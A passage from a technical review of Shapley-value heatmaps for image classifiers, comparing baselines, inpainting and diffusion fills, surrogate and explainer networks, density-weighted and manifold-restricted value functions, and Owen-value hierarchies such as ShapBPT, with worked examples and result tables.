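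They propose using a realistic image of class B as the baseline. One of their examples, apples and oranges, shows how this changes the question from what makes an object an apple to what distinguishes it from an orange. The two players are shape and colour. Suppose the apple score is 1 for a round red object, the orange score is 1 for a round orange one, and both are 0 otherwise. The output to explain is the apple score minus the orange score. With a black baseline, the difference is 0 until both the shape and the colour of the apple are present, so each gets 0.5. With an orange as the baseline, the shape is the same in both images and gets 0, while the colour changes the output from −1 to 1 and gets 2.

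Features that match the baseline receive no attribution. This hid the toucan's dark parts, but it is useful here because it excludes the features that the two classes share.

The baseline must differ from the picture only where it has to. GANMEX therefore looks for an image $b$ that is close to the picture $x$, looks real and belongs to class B according to the classifier:

$$\arg\min_b \bigl[\lVert x - b\rVert - \log P_{\text{real}}(b) - \log f_B(b)\bigr].$$

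To find the baseline, Shih and colleagues train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The classifier under study classifies the generated images. For an explanation of why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped left side of the 0, erases its upper right corner and closes the lower loop. The heatmap then marks the strokes that changed.

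Shih and colleagues tested the baselines on images made by pasting objects onto scenes, with each combination of object and scene as a class of its own. If two classes share the scene, the attribution should fall on the object, and if they share the object, it should fall on the scene. The score is the average absolute attribution per pixel in the shared area divided by that in the area that differs, so lower is better. These are the results for Integrated Gradients:

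| Baseline | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Random real images of the rival class | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Generated image of the rival class | 0.46 | 1.03 |

The generated baseline scores best in both columns, but most of the improvement in the second comes from using any images of the rival class, generated or not. Even the best score in the second column is slightly above 1, so the shared object still received as much attribution per pixel as the scene that distinguished the classes. The GANMEX paper also shows DeepSHAP heatmaps with these baselines, but these scores don't cover DeepSHAP.

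In another test, Shih and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A heatmap that explains the classifier should change as the weights do. With the zero baseline, heatmaps from several methods still showed the digit, while with GANMEX they broke up. But the GANMEX baselines had changed too, because the generator depends on the classifier. With a generator trained without the classifier, the baselines and heatmaps stayed much the same. At least part of the improvement therefore comes from making a new baseline for each randomized network.

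Generated baselines also add the generator's errors to the heatmap. If the generator changes the background unnecessarily, the background can receive credit, and if it leaves a relevant detail unchanged, that detail gets none. Shih and colleagues found that quality depended on the number of classes, the number of images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task.

*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) avoids half-masked images by using five attributes of a face as the players (youth, heavy makeup, blond hair, baldness and maleness). A generator edits the chosen attributes and leaves the others unchanged, so every coalition corresponds to a complete face. The Shapley values divide the difference in score between the original face and the fully edited one among the attributes.

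In one example, the edits lower a classifier's score for how attractive a face is from 0.73 to 0.12. Baldness accounts for −0.34 of the change and loss of youth for −0.28, while the other three edits have small effects. These numbers are easier to understand than a heatmap, but they don't show which parts of the image the classifier uses, and it may depend on something outside the list of edits. The generator can also reintroduce correlation, since it may make a face look older when the user asks only for baldness. Lahiri and colleagues plan to address such side effects with causal graphs. They present four pairs of faces as evidence and don't compare their method with other baselines.

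### Choosing and reporting a baseline

These proposals still require researchers to make choices, and readers need to know what they chose. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, though it is not an agreed standard. For Shapley heatmaps of images, the most important items are the output explained (a raw class score or a probability), the players, the baseline or background set and its size, the value function, and the number of samples with their random seeds. A short entry could read: "ResNet50, raw score for egret; 196 square patches; 100 random training images, seed 7; marginal values; 2,000 orders." The checklist also includes how researchers processed the heatmap for display, since taking absolute values or cutting off small values can hide negative attributions.

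Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, and as a failure only when researchers leave their baseline unnamed or present attributions that depend on an adjustable setting as the single right answer. Hentschel's "canonical" background needs this qualification too. It is canonical for the question of why an output differs from the average, and in practice it also depends on how many images the user selects.

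The survey also says that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or mean image is more suitable. Ren and colleagues' ratios only partly support this advice. On MNIST, the blurred and mean baselines removed joint effects much better than the zero baseline did, but on CIFAR-10 both were slightly worse.

Recommendations for specialised images can be more specific. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies of software that analyses digitised tissue slides. They advise against covering tissue with black or any other solid colour, because this creates patterns that no slide contains. They suggest blurring, filling from neighbouring tissue, or small colour changes that imitate differences in staining. For DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, they recommend testing several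 baselines. They recommend SHAP itself only for models whose inputs a pathologist can interpret, such as cell densities or gland counts, and warn that its results depend on how the user samples the background.

Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting a gradient-based method together with one that perturbs the image, and describing where the two disagree. As with deletion tests, agreement is stronger evidence if the two methods use different replacements. It also helps to show heatmaps for several baselines, such as black, white and a background set, side by side instead of averaging them, because averaging can cancel opposite attributions.

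The choice of baselines should follow from what the user wants to know:

| Question | Suitable baseline or background set |
| --- | --- |
| Why does this image score higher than usual? | Random training images, or training images with a neutral score |
| Why is it above the threshold? | Images that score close to the threshold |
| Why class A and not class B? | Real or generated images of class B |
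| What does fine detail add to colour and broad shape? | A blurred copy of the image |

The right baseline depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer. If an image shows an egret standing in water and the baseline is a realistic image of a crane in the same water, the water gets no credit because it is the same in both images. This suits a user who asks why the classifier chose egret over crane. An auditor who suspects that the classifier recognises both birds by the water needs a baseline without water, such as the same egret on grass.

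## Tests of filling in missing pixels from the rest of the image

Even with a well-chosen baseline, most masked images look unlike any photograph, because the baseline doesn't depend on the pixels that remain visible. Some researchers therefore fill the masked regions with content that fits the rest of the image, or train a second network to make predictions from incomplete images. Both approaches estimate conditional Shapley values, so they can give credit to pixels that the classifier doesn't use. Other researchers instead give the unrealistic images less weight or discard them.

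### Completing digits with a generative model

Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate conditional Shapley values. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. For MNIST the code has 16 numbers. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder learns to turn a whole digit into a distribution over codes, and a decoder learns to turn codes back into digits.
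2. A second encoder receives only the visible pixels, with the hidden ones set to −1, a value that no real pixel has. It learns to produce the same distribution over codes as the first encoder.
3. For each coalition, the method draws codes from the second encoder, decodes them into complete digits and averages the classifier's outputs for those digits.

If $r(z \mid x_S)$ is the second encoder and $p(x' \mid z)$ the decoder, the estimated conditional distribution is

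$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

Nobody knows the true conditional distribution of handwritten digits, so Frye and colleagues check their estimate indirectly. They hide part of a digit, estimate the classifier's output from the visible part, and compute the squared difference from its output for the whole digit. The average error on MNIST was 0.0448 when they filled in the hidden pixels from other digits, as in marginal Shapley values, and 0.0257 when they used the autoencoder. Because the conditional expectation minimises this error by definition, the test shows how well a method estimates conditional values, but not whether those are the right values to use.

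Frye and colleagues also compared heatmaps of conditional and marginal Shapley values for a network that classifies 98% of the digits correctly. The conditional heatmaps clearly showed the pen strokes and a few important areas beside them, while the marginal ones were fainter and more diffuse. The researchers regard the clearer maps as more interpretable. But conditional values also reflect which pixels are informative about the digit, so a clear outline doesn't prove that the network relies on those pixels.

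Their analysis by coalition size is more informative. It showed that pixels changed the marginal value function mainly when most of the digit was already visible, because the network couldn't recognize heavily spliced digits. Pixels affected the conditional value function when far fewer of them were visible.

Yeh and colleagues point out that the autoencoder generates the whole image, including the pixels that were supposed to stay fixed, so a completed digit may differ from the original even in its visible part. Inpainting avoids this by generating only the hidden region.

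### Inpainting photographs

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added the inpainting network DeepFill-v1 to three attribution methods, none of which was SHAP. The first slides a grey patch across the picture and records how far the class probability falls. The second is LIME, which greys out random sets of superpixels. The third, a simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, searches for the smallest region it must blur to reduce the class probability to chance.

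One of their examples shows why the choice of fill matters. For a photograph of a freight car, a ResNet50 gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, while greying out much of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. A method that uses grey would therefore attribute much of the prediction to the background. With inpainting, the probability fell much less in both cases.

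Grey superpixels also pushed the classifier towards particular classes. In LIME's calculations for 200 photographs, the classifier gave about a fifth of the masked images one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. With inpainting, it spread its labels almost evenly.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested the heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box drawn from the heatmap fails to match the object's true box. Lower is better for both measures:

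| Method | Localisation error, original | With inpainting | Deletion area, original | With inpainting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, simplified | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The gains in localisation are small, and localisation is a poor measure of what the classifier uses, since it may rely on the background. The deletion results are stronger evidence than usual, because inpainting did better on a test that should have favoured the original methods. The test replaced deleted pixels with zeros, apparently the same grey that the original sliding patch and LIME use. Inpainting may have done better partly because it reduces noise. The classifier often gave LIME's grey images a class probability near zero whichever superpixels were hidden, which makes it hard to estimate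 the effect of any one superpixel from a limited number of samples. LIME's heatmaps also varied less between random seeds with inpainting, although the original version was more stable for pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

### When the inpainter restores the object

An inpainter may put back what the mask removed, as in the earlier husky example. To measure how often the evidence survives when the mask covers a whole object, Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs and classified the results with another network. It still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with noise. The inpainter therefore seldom restored a bird that was completely hidden.

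Restoring a partly hidden object is more common, but its effect depends on the attribution method. Suppose a freight car covers four patches, and the inpainter can complete the car from any one of them. Removing one patch at a time has no effect, so the sliding-patch method gives all four patches zero. Shapley values also include coalitions in which the whole car is hidden. The first patch revealed restores the car and gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives each patch a quarter of the total. As with identical pixels, this equal split is correct under the conditional definition but doesn't show which patch the classifier responds to.

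Filling in a hidden background around a visible object is harder for the inpainter. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 photographs of birds, DeepFill-v1 put feathers and beaks in the background. They explain that the model learned to fill holes in a scene, not to invent a scene around an object. A Shapley calculation requires both, because many coalitions hide most of the picture.

The inpainter's errors become part of the heatmap. Suppose a classifier uses only the bird's pixels and gives an image of an egret on water a score of 1. With nothing visible, its expected score is 0.1. With only the water visible, the expected score would be 0.3 if the missing pixels were filled in as often with an egret as they are in real images. But the inpainter was trained on too many images of egrets on water, and it paints an egret often enough to raise the score to 0.7. The water's Shapley value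 is half the rise from 0.1, so it should be 0.1 but comes out as 0.3. The bird's value falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the water's extra 0.2 comes from the inpainter alone.

### Diffusion models and their cost

Diffusion models produce more varied and realistic content than older inpainters, and they also suit the conditional definition. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a study of images from particle detectors with dead sensors, describes the mathematics of a method that keeps the working sensors' readings fixed and draws the missing ones from their distribution given those readings. If a diffusion model did the same for hidden patches, the average of the classifier's outputs over many draws would estimate the conditional value function. However, the draws would come from the distribution the diffusion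 model has learned, so the problem of the egret and the water remains.

There is also evidence that current models struggle to fill large gaps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace the most important patches with content from the classifier's second-choice class. It replaces at most half the image, because beyond that the model often adds another object instead. The paper also notes that Stable Diffusion fails to capture some of ImageNet's finely distinguished classes. Filling a gap without specifying a class may cause fewer additions, but the model still couldn't correctly complete a photograph of, for example, a bird species it can't generate.

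*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) combines diffusion with a method related to Shapley values to explain classifiers that use both an image and a text. Its two players are the whole image and the whole text, so there are only four coalitions. It reports the joint effect of image and text as a separate value, whereas ordinary Shapley values would split it equally between them. This shows that diffusion and this kind of attribution can work together, but the method doesn't divide credit among the parts of an image.

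With more players, computing time becomes the main obstacle. DeepFill-v1 takes 0.2 seconds on one graphics card to fill an image of 512 by 512 pixels. At that speed, the 2,148 evaluations that KernelSHAP uses by default for 50 superpixels would take about seven minutes with one filling per coalition, and over an hour with ten. Diffusion models need many passes through a network for each filling. *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random* (2026) uses 100 sampling steps to test diffusion inpainting on photographs of faces. With that many steps, the same 2,148 evaluations would take at least 214,800 passes for one photograph. This explains why Blücher and colleagues left diffusion filling out of their Shapley calculations, even with only 25 superpixels.

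### Surrogates that predict from part of an image

The second method of Frye and colleagues avoids generating pixels. It trains a surrogate, a second network $g$ that receives an incomplete image and predicts what the classifier $f$ would output for the whole one. During training, the algorithm picks an image, hides a random part of it and adjusts the surrogate to reduce the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\bigl(f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr)^2.$$

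The surrogate can't see the hidden pixels, so it has to give one answer for all images that look the same in the visible part. For a given visible part, the expected error is

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - g(x_S)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the surrogate. The second is zero when the surrogate outputs the average of the classifier's outputs over those images. This average is the conditional value function. If three equally likely images share the same visible half and the classifier outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for them, the surrogate's best output is their average, 0.6.

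Frye and colleagues compared both methods with marginal filling. For the drug survey they could also calculate the lowest achievable error, because the data consist of only ten yes-or-no answers:

| Data | Marginal filling | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Lowest achievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

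On the survey data, the surrogate removed about 97% of the avoidable error and the autoencoder about half. The surrogate's results also varied less when Frye and colleagues repeated the training, and it needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for equally precise estimates. However, every new classifier needs its own surrogate, whereas one autoencoder can serve all classifiers trained on the same data.

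### Producing a heatmap in one pass

A surrogate reduces the cost of each coalition to a single prediction, but a heatmap still requires many coalitions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a further network, the explainer, to output all the attributions at once. The explainer never sees a correct Shapley value during training. Instead, the algorithm draws an image and a coalition $S$, adds up the explainer's attributions $\phi_i(x)$ for the visible players, and compares the sum with the change in the surrogate's output:

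$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2.$$

FastSHAP draws the coalitions with the same weights as KernelSHAP. An explainer that minimises this loss and satisfies the efficiency axiom outputs exact Shapley values. To satisfy the axiom, it divides any difference between the sum of the attributions and the required total equally among the players.

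Its surrogate is trained to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the surrogate's, instead of the squared error. The optimal surrogate is the same, because only the term $-\sum_y f_y(x)\ln g_y(x_S)$ in the divergence depends on the surrogate, and the average of this term over all images with the same visible part is lowest when each $g_y$ equals the average of $f_y$ over those images.

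Jethani and colleagues report that KernelSHAP and similar estimators needed 200 to 2,000 times as many model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy on tabular data. They also report that FastSHAP beat Integrated Gradients and other gradient-based methods on photographs, in tests that kept or removed the top-ranked pixels.

A fast heatmap doesn't necessarily show conditional values, because the speed comes from the explainer, which can be used without the surrogate that makes the filled-in pixels realistic. FastSHAP was about as accurate when Jethani and colleagues trained it on marginal values or a fixed baseline instead. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also trains a network to output Shapley values quickly, but it fills the gaps from random rows of the dataset, which gives marginal values.

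### Vision transformers and later versions

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applies the same two steps to transformers that divide an image into 196 patches. Its method, ViT Shapley, first fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images, with the attention layers set to ignore the hidden patches. It then trains an explainer to output the 196 attributions. The alternative, KernelSHAP, needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for one prediction.

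They found that training with random masking is important for transformers to handle incomplete images properly. This supports the earlier doubt about dropping half the patches from an ordinary transformer. However, their comparison of masking methods measures how far predictions for masked images diverge from those for whole images. The surrogate is trained to reduce the same quantity, so its good score is unsurprising.

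Covert and colleagues also prove a limit on the explainer's error. If its loss exceeds the loss of exact Shapley values by $\Delta$, the average distance between its heatmap and the exact one is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,\Delta}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}.$$

For 196 patches and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the limit is about 0.034. It guarantees that better training eventually leads to the right values, but users can't use it to verify a finished explainer because they don't know the loss of the exact values. It also applies only to the surrogate's Shapley values, not the original classifier's.

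ViT Shapley did better overall than attention-based, gradient-based and other masking-based methods on images from ten ImageNet classes, photographs of pets, and X-rays of bones and joints. The tests included insertion and deletion, as well as retraining on images with the top-ranked patches removed.

*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) presents a more recent successor to FastSHAP that estimates weighted Shapley values, which let coalitions of some sizes count more than others. Weighted values satisfy the symmetry, linearity and null-player axioms but not, in general, efficiency. For images, Panda and colleagues give more weight to coalitions with many visible pixels, which should also reduce the influence of heavily masked images. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When pixels were revealed in order of importance,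 its score for classification accuracy was on average 27% better than FastSHAP's. Once trained, both methods explained 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for Integrated Gradients. Because FW-Shapley estimates weighted values, its higher score doesn't mean that it estimates ordinary Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP.

### Whether a surrogate explains the original classifier

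The surrogate learns only from the classifier's outputs for whole images, so the heatmap depends on how the surrogate, not the classifier, responds to incomplete ones. Covert and colleagues suggest that developers who control the classifier's training can avoid the need for a surrogate by training the classifier itself on randomly masked images. This doesn't help anyone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

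Yeh and colleagues raise a further objection, which arises because the training set is finite. They prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error outputs the average over the training images that exactly match the visible part. Such a surrogate would produce a nearly uniform heatmap for a training photograph, whatever the classifier does, which is the same flaw that Sundararajan and Najmi found in averaging over matching examples.

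Real surrogates don't seem to go this far. A surrogate that had only memorised its training images would do badly on new ones, but Frye and colleagues' surrogates had low error on test data. In Yeh and colleagues' own ImageNet examples, the surrogate's heatmap for an alligator covered the animal rather than the whole picture. Yeh and colleagues accept that strong regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising, may prevent the collapse. They still object that the surrogate ignores how the classifier behaves on anything other than the training images.

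Surrogates with similarly low errors can also produce different heatmaps. Yeh and colleagues trained a model to predict income from census data, deliberately made it biased by sex, and then altered its surrogate to hide the bias. The surrogate's validation error hardly changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277, but the Shapley value for sex fell by more than half.

Frye and colleagues had earlier obtained a more favourable result with the same census data. They altered the income model, rather than the tool that explains it, so that the marginal value for sex fell to zero while 98.5% of the model's predictions stayed the same. Conditional values from their autoencoder were similar before and after the change. When Yeh and colleagues also altered the model but estimated conditional values by sampling, the value for sex again fell by more than half. Their estimate of each input's likelihood had a fixed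 minimum, so some unrealistic inputs may have kept enough weight to affect the result.

### Weighting outputs by how realistic the image is

Yeh and colleagues propose to keep the baseline and multiply each output by the probability density $p$ of the masked image:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}).$$

Under this method, if a classifier calls every image with black squares a dog, its high scores for those images count for little because the images are so improbable. A network trained to tell real images from masked ones is used to estimate an image's probability density. If the network gives an image a probability $D$ of being real, the density is proportional to $D/(1-D)$. Training this network took 74 seconds for 50 ImageNet classes, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate model. In the census experiment, tampering with the model barely changed the Shapley value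 for sex.

They compared the method, called Joint Baseline Shapley, with a plain baseline and a surrogate on a ResNet-18 that classifies 80% of the photographs from these 50 classes correctly. Each heatmap used only 10 random orders and still took about 1,800 seconds, whichever value function they chose. They ran deletion tests on 50 photographs, once for the classifier's output and once for the output multiplied by the density. Lower is better for both. The last row gives the rank correlation between the summed attributions of random groups of pixels and the drop when those pixels are removed, where higher is better:

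| Test | Joint Baseline | Plain baseline | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, output × density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Deletion, output only | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| Correlation with random removals | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.119 |

The plain baseline and Joint Baseline each do best in the deletion test that measures the quantity they divide up. Based on these results, a user who wants to explain the classifier's output would choose the plain baseline. The surrogate does worst in all three tests, but a deletion test on masked images isn't a fair measure of a method designed to avoid such images. With 50 photographs and 10 orders per heatmap, the gap of 0.007 between the surrogate and Joint Baseline in the second row is too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

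Taufiq and colleagues object that Yeh and colleagues' method explains the product of the model's output and the data density instead of the output itself. They give the example $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$, with two independent standard normal features. The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on $x_2$. When the method averages over many baselines, it therefore gives zero credit to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, and all the credit to $x_2$.

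The same thing can happen with images. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.5 for every picture. Let the relative density be 1 for a whole photograph of two patches, 0.1 with either patch blacked out and 0.01 with both blacked out. The value function multiplies the output by the density, so it rises from 0.005 to 0.05 and then 0.5 as the patches appear, and each patch gets about 0.25. The heatmap shows strong evidence in both patches, although neither affects the classifier's output.

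### Discarding unrealistic images

The method of Taufiq and colleagues, ManifoldShap, fills the gaps from a background set, as marginal values do, but then ignores the results that look unrealistic. If $Z$ is the set of realistic inputs, the value function is

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}_Z(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_Z(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]},$$

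where $\mathbf{1}_Z$ is 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. In practice, a second classifier makes this judgement. Suppose five spliced images have outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first two look realistic. The marginal value function is their average, 0.40, while ManifoldShap uses 0.85.

In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.85, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of the data points, compared with more than 30% for conditional values. After Taufiq and colleagues altered the model on unrealistic inputs, the figure was about 10%, compared with more than half for marginal values. On the criminal-justice data, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked the misleading added columns first. This last result follows partly from the test's design, because the researchers altered the model only outside $Z$, and ManifoldShap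 ignores everything outside $Z$. A user wouldn't know where a model's outputs go wrong and could draw the boundary of $Z$ in the wrong place.

Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in the size of $Z$. A large set includes more unrealistic inputs and brings the results closer to marginal values. A small set protects better against misbehaviour on such inputs, but makes the attributions depend more on the data and less on what the model uses. They warn that this becomes a serious problem when realistic inputs occupy a very small part of the input space, as photographs do.

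Their experiments use synthetic features and tables, where many splices pass the filter. With photographs, nearly all would fail. If one splice in a thousand passed, collecting ten for each of 2,148 coalitions would take about 21 million attempts. Because pixels are correlated, the filter would also restore credit to pixels the classifier doesn't use. In the earlier example, two pixels are always equal and the classifier uses only the first. When the second pixel is visible and lit, the filter rejects every splice in which the first is dark, so each pixel gets 1/4, as with conditional values.

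## Tests of grouping correlated pixels

Grouping changes the players, whereas filling gaps from the rest of the image changes only the masked images. If neighbouring pixels carry the same information, the whole region can be treated as a single player. This removes an odd effect of conditional values, where a region's total credit depends on how many pixels it has. In the earlier example, the single pixel and the region of ninety-nine identical pixels each receive 0.375 if the region is one player.

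### How merging changes the totals

Consider an image with three patches, two showing the same plumage and one showing the beak. The classifier outputs 1 if the beak and at least one plumage patch are visible, and 0 otherwise. When the patches are revealed one at a time, the beak adds 1 unless it comes first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each plumage patch gets 1/6, or 1/3 for the pair. If the two plumage patches are grouped as one player, the output is 1 only when both players are visible, so each gets 1/2. Grouping raises the plumage's credit from 1/3 to 1/2, although the classifier and the image are unchanged.

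Merging can also lower a group's credit. If the classification requires all three patches, each gets 1/3 of the credit, and merging the two plumage patches lowers their combined share from 2/3 to 1/2.

Both results follow from how the Shapley value splits each joint effect, or Harsanyi dividend, equally among the players involved. If an effect involves $g$ pixels inside the group and $o$ players outside it, the group's pixels get a total share of $g/(g+o)$ as separate players but $1/(1+o)$ when merged into one. These shares are equal if $g = 1$ or $o = 0$. A group's Shapley value can therefore differ from the sum of its members' values only if two or more members act jointly with something outside the group.

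### The Owen value

Merging loses the detail inside a group. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, keeps it by dividing the credit first among the groups and then within each one. It averages over the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another, with no outsider in between. While one group's pixels are arriving, every other group is either completely visible or completely hidden. For a pixel $i$ in a group $G$ of $t$ pixels, with $m$ groups in all, the formula is

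$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H}\ \sum_{S \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}}\,\frac{1}{t\binom{t-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\bigr],$$

where $H$ runs over all sets of other groups and $Q_H$ contains all the pixels in those groups.

A picture of two by two pixels is small enough to work through. Pixels 1 and 2, in the top row, show plumage. Below them, pixel 3 shows the beak and pixel 4 the sky. The classifier is the first one above, so it ignores the sky. If each row is a group, the value of pixel 1 is the average of four comparisons:

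| Already visible | Output before | Output with pixel 1 added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| pixel 2 | 0 | 0 |
| pixels 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| pixels 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

Pixel 1 therefore gets 1/4, and so does pixel 2. Pixel 3 changes the output whenever the top row is already visible, which gives it 1/2. Grouping the pixels by column gives a different answer:

| Method | Pixel 1 (plumage) | Pixel 2 (plumage) | Pixel 3 (beak) | Pixel 4 (sky) |
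| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Owen value, rows | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Owen value, columns | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

When the pixels are grouped by column, pixel 2 gets no credit. If its column is added first, the beak is missing, and if it is added second, the plumage is already there from pixel 1. The classifier treats the two plumage pixels identically, but the Owen value guarantees them equal credit only if they belong to the same group.

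Grouping by rows uses twelve of the sixteen coalitions and leaves out the four that combine one pixel from each row. Deeper hierarchies save far more. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, count the evaluations for a tree that halves every region $d$ times. Besides the empty and the full image, it needs

$$a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2, \qquad a(0) = 0.$$

For $n = 2^d$ pixels this comes to $\tfrac23(n^2 - 1)$. (The solution printed in the paper has an exponent that is one too small.) Sixteen pixels take 170 evaluations instead of 65,534. An image of 256 by 256 pixels would still take about 2.9 billion, so practical tools stop long before they reach single pixels.

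### The Partition explainer's grid

SHAP's Partition explainer builds its tree of rectangles by halving each one along its longer side. If $T$ is a rectangle, $T_1$ the half that contains pixel $i$, $T_2$ the other half and $Q$ the pixels already visible, the rule is

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1).$$

In a rectangle that stays whole, every pixel gets an equal share of $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)$.

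The user sets the number of evaluations. According to Rashid and colleagues, the algorithm always splits the region with the largest total credit next, and each split takes two evaluations. Dividing the whole picture into 16 rectangles takes 170 evaluations, and 32 rectangles take 682. A run with 500 evaluations therefore can't divide the whole picture into 32 rectangles, and fine detail appears only in regions that already have high credit. If positive and negative evidence cancel inside a region, its total is near zero and the algorithm may never split it.

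Stopping early also gives credit to unused pixels. In the two-by-two picture, a single cut between the rows would give the beak and the sky 1/4 each. The table shows that the direction of the cut also matters, and side length can't determine that direction in a square image.

### Regions that follow the colours

ShapBPT keeps the Owen rule and the limited budget but replaces the rectangles with regions that follow the picture's colours. It builds the hierarchy from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions for which the merged region has the smallest value of

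$$(\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}.$$

The squared colour range is a sum over the three colour channels, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. The explanation then follows the merges in reverse, starting with the whole image and moving to smaller regions. On 100 photographs, leaving out the colour term lowered the best overlap between heatmap and object by 24%, and leaving out the perimeter term lowered it by 4%.

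Rashid and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, an object detector, a network for facial attributes and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. The clearest result comes from a test without any network. It uses a formula that outputs the visible fraction of an object $G$:

$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

The correct attribution gives equal credit to every pixel of the object and none to other pixels. Because the contributions are additive, exact Owen values give this answer with any hierarchy, and errors come only from regions still unsplit when the evaluations run out. On 574 images, the colour-based regions did better than the rectangles with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, and the rectangles needed a much larger budget to match them. This is good evidence that colour-based regions locate an object in fewer evaluations. But the formula doesn't take masked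 images as input, so the test excludes any errors that can arise when a network processes them.

The evidence from trained networks is more mixed. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, ran both hierarchies on five datasets and averaged the results over three networks. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion:

| Dataset | Deletion, rectangles | Deletion, colour regions | Insertion, rectangles | Insertion, colour regions |
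| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.280 | 0.175 | 0.847 | 0.792 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.843 | 0.811 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.384 | 0.330 | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| Waterbirds | 0.280 | 0.292 | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| TissueMNIST (tissue) | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.552 | 0.452 |

Colour regions score better than rectangles on deletion in four datasets and worse on insertion in the same four. Subtracting deletion from insertion, as in the symmetric relevance gain, gives colour regions the higher score on ImageNet (0.617 against 0.567) and rectangles the higher score on TissueMNIST (0.409 against 0.313). On the other three datasets, the scores differ by less than 0.025.

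Twenty students ranked four kinds of heatmap for four photographs each. ShapBPT, which uses colour regions, came first in 51% of the rankings, compared with 6% for the rectangles. The students said they liked its crisp, clean maps, but the crispness comes from the shape of the regions and doesn't show that a map is correct.

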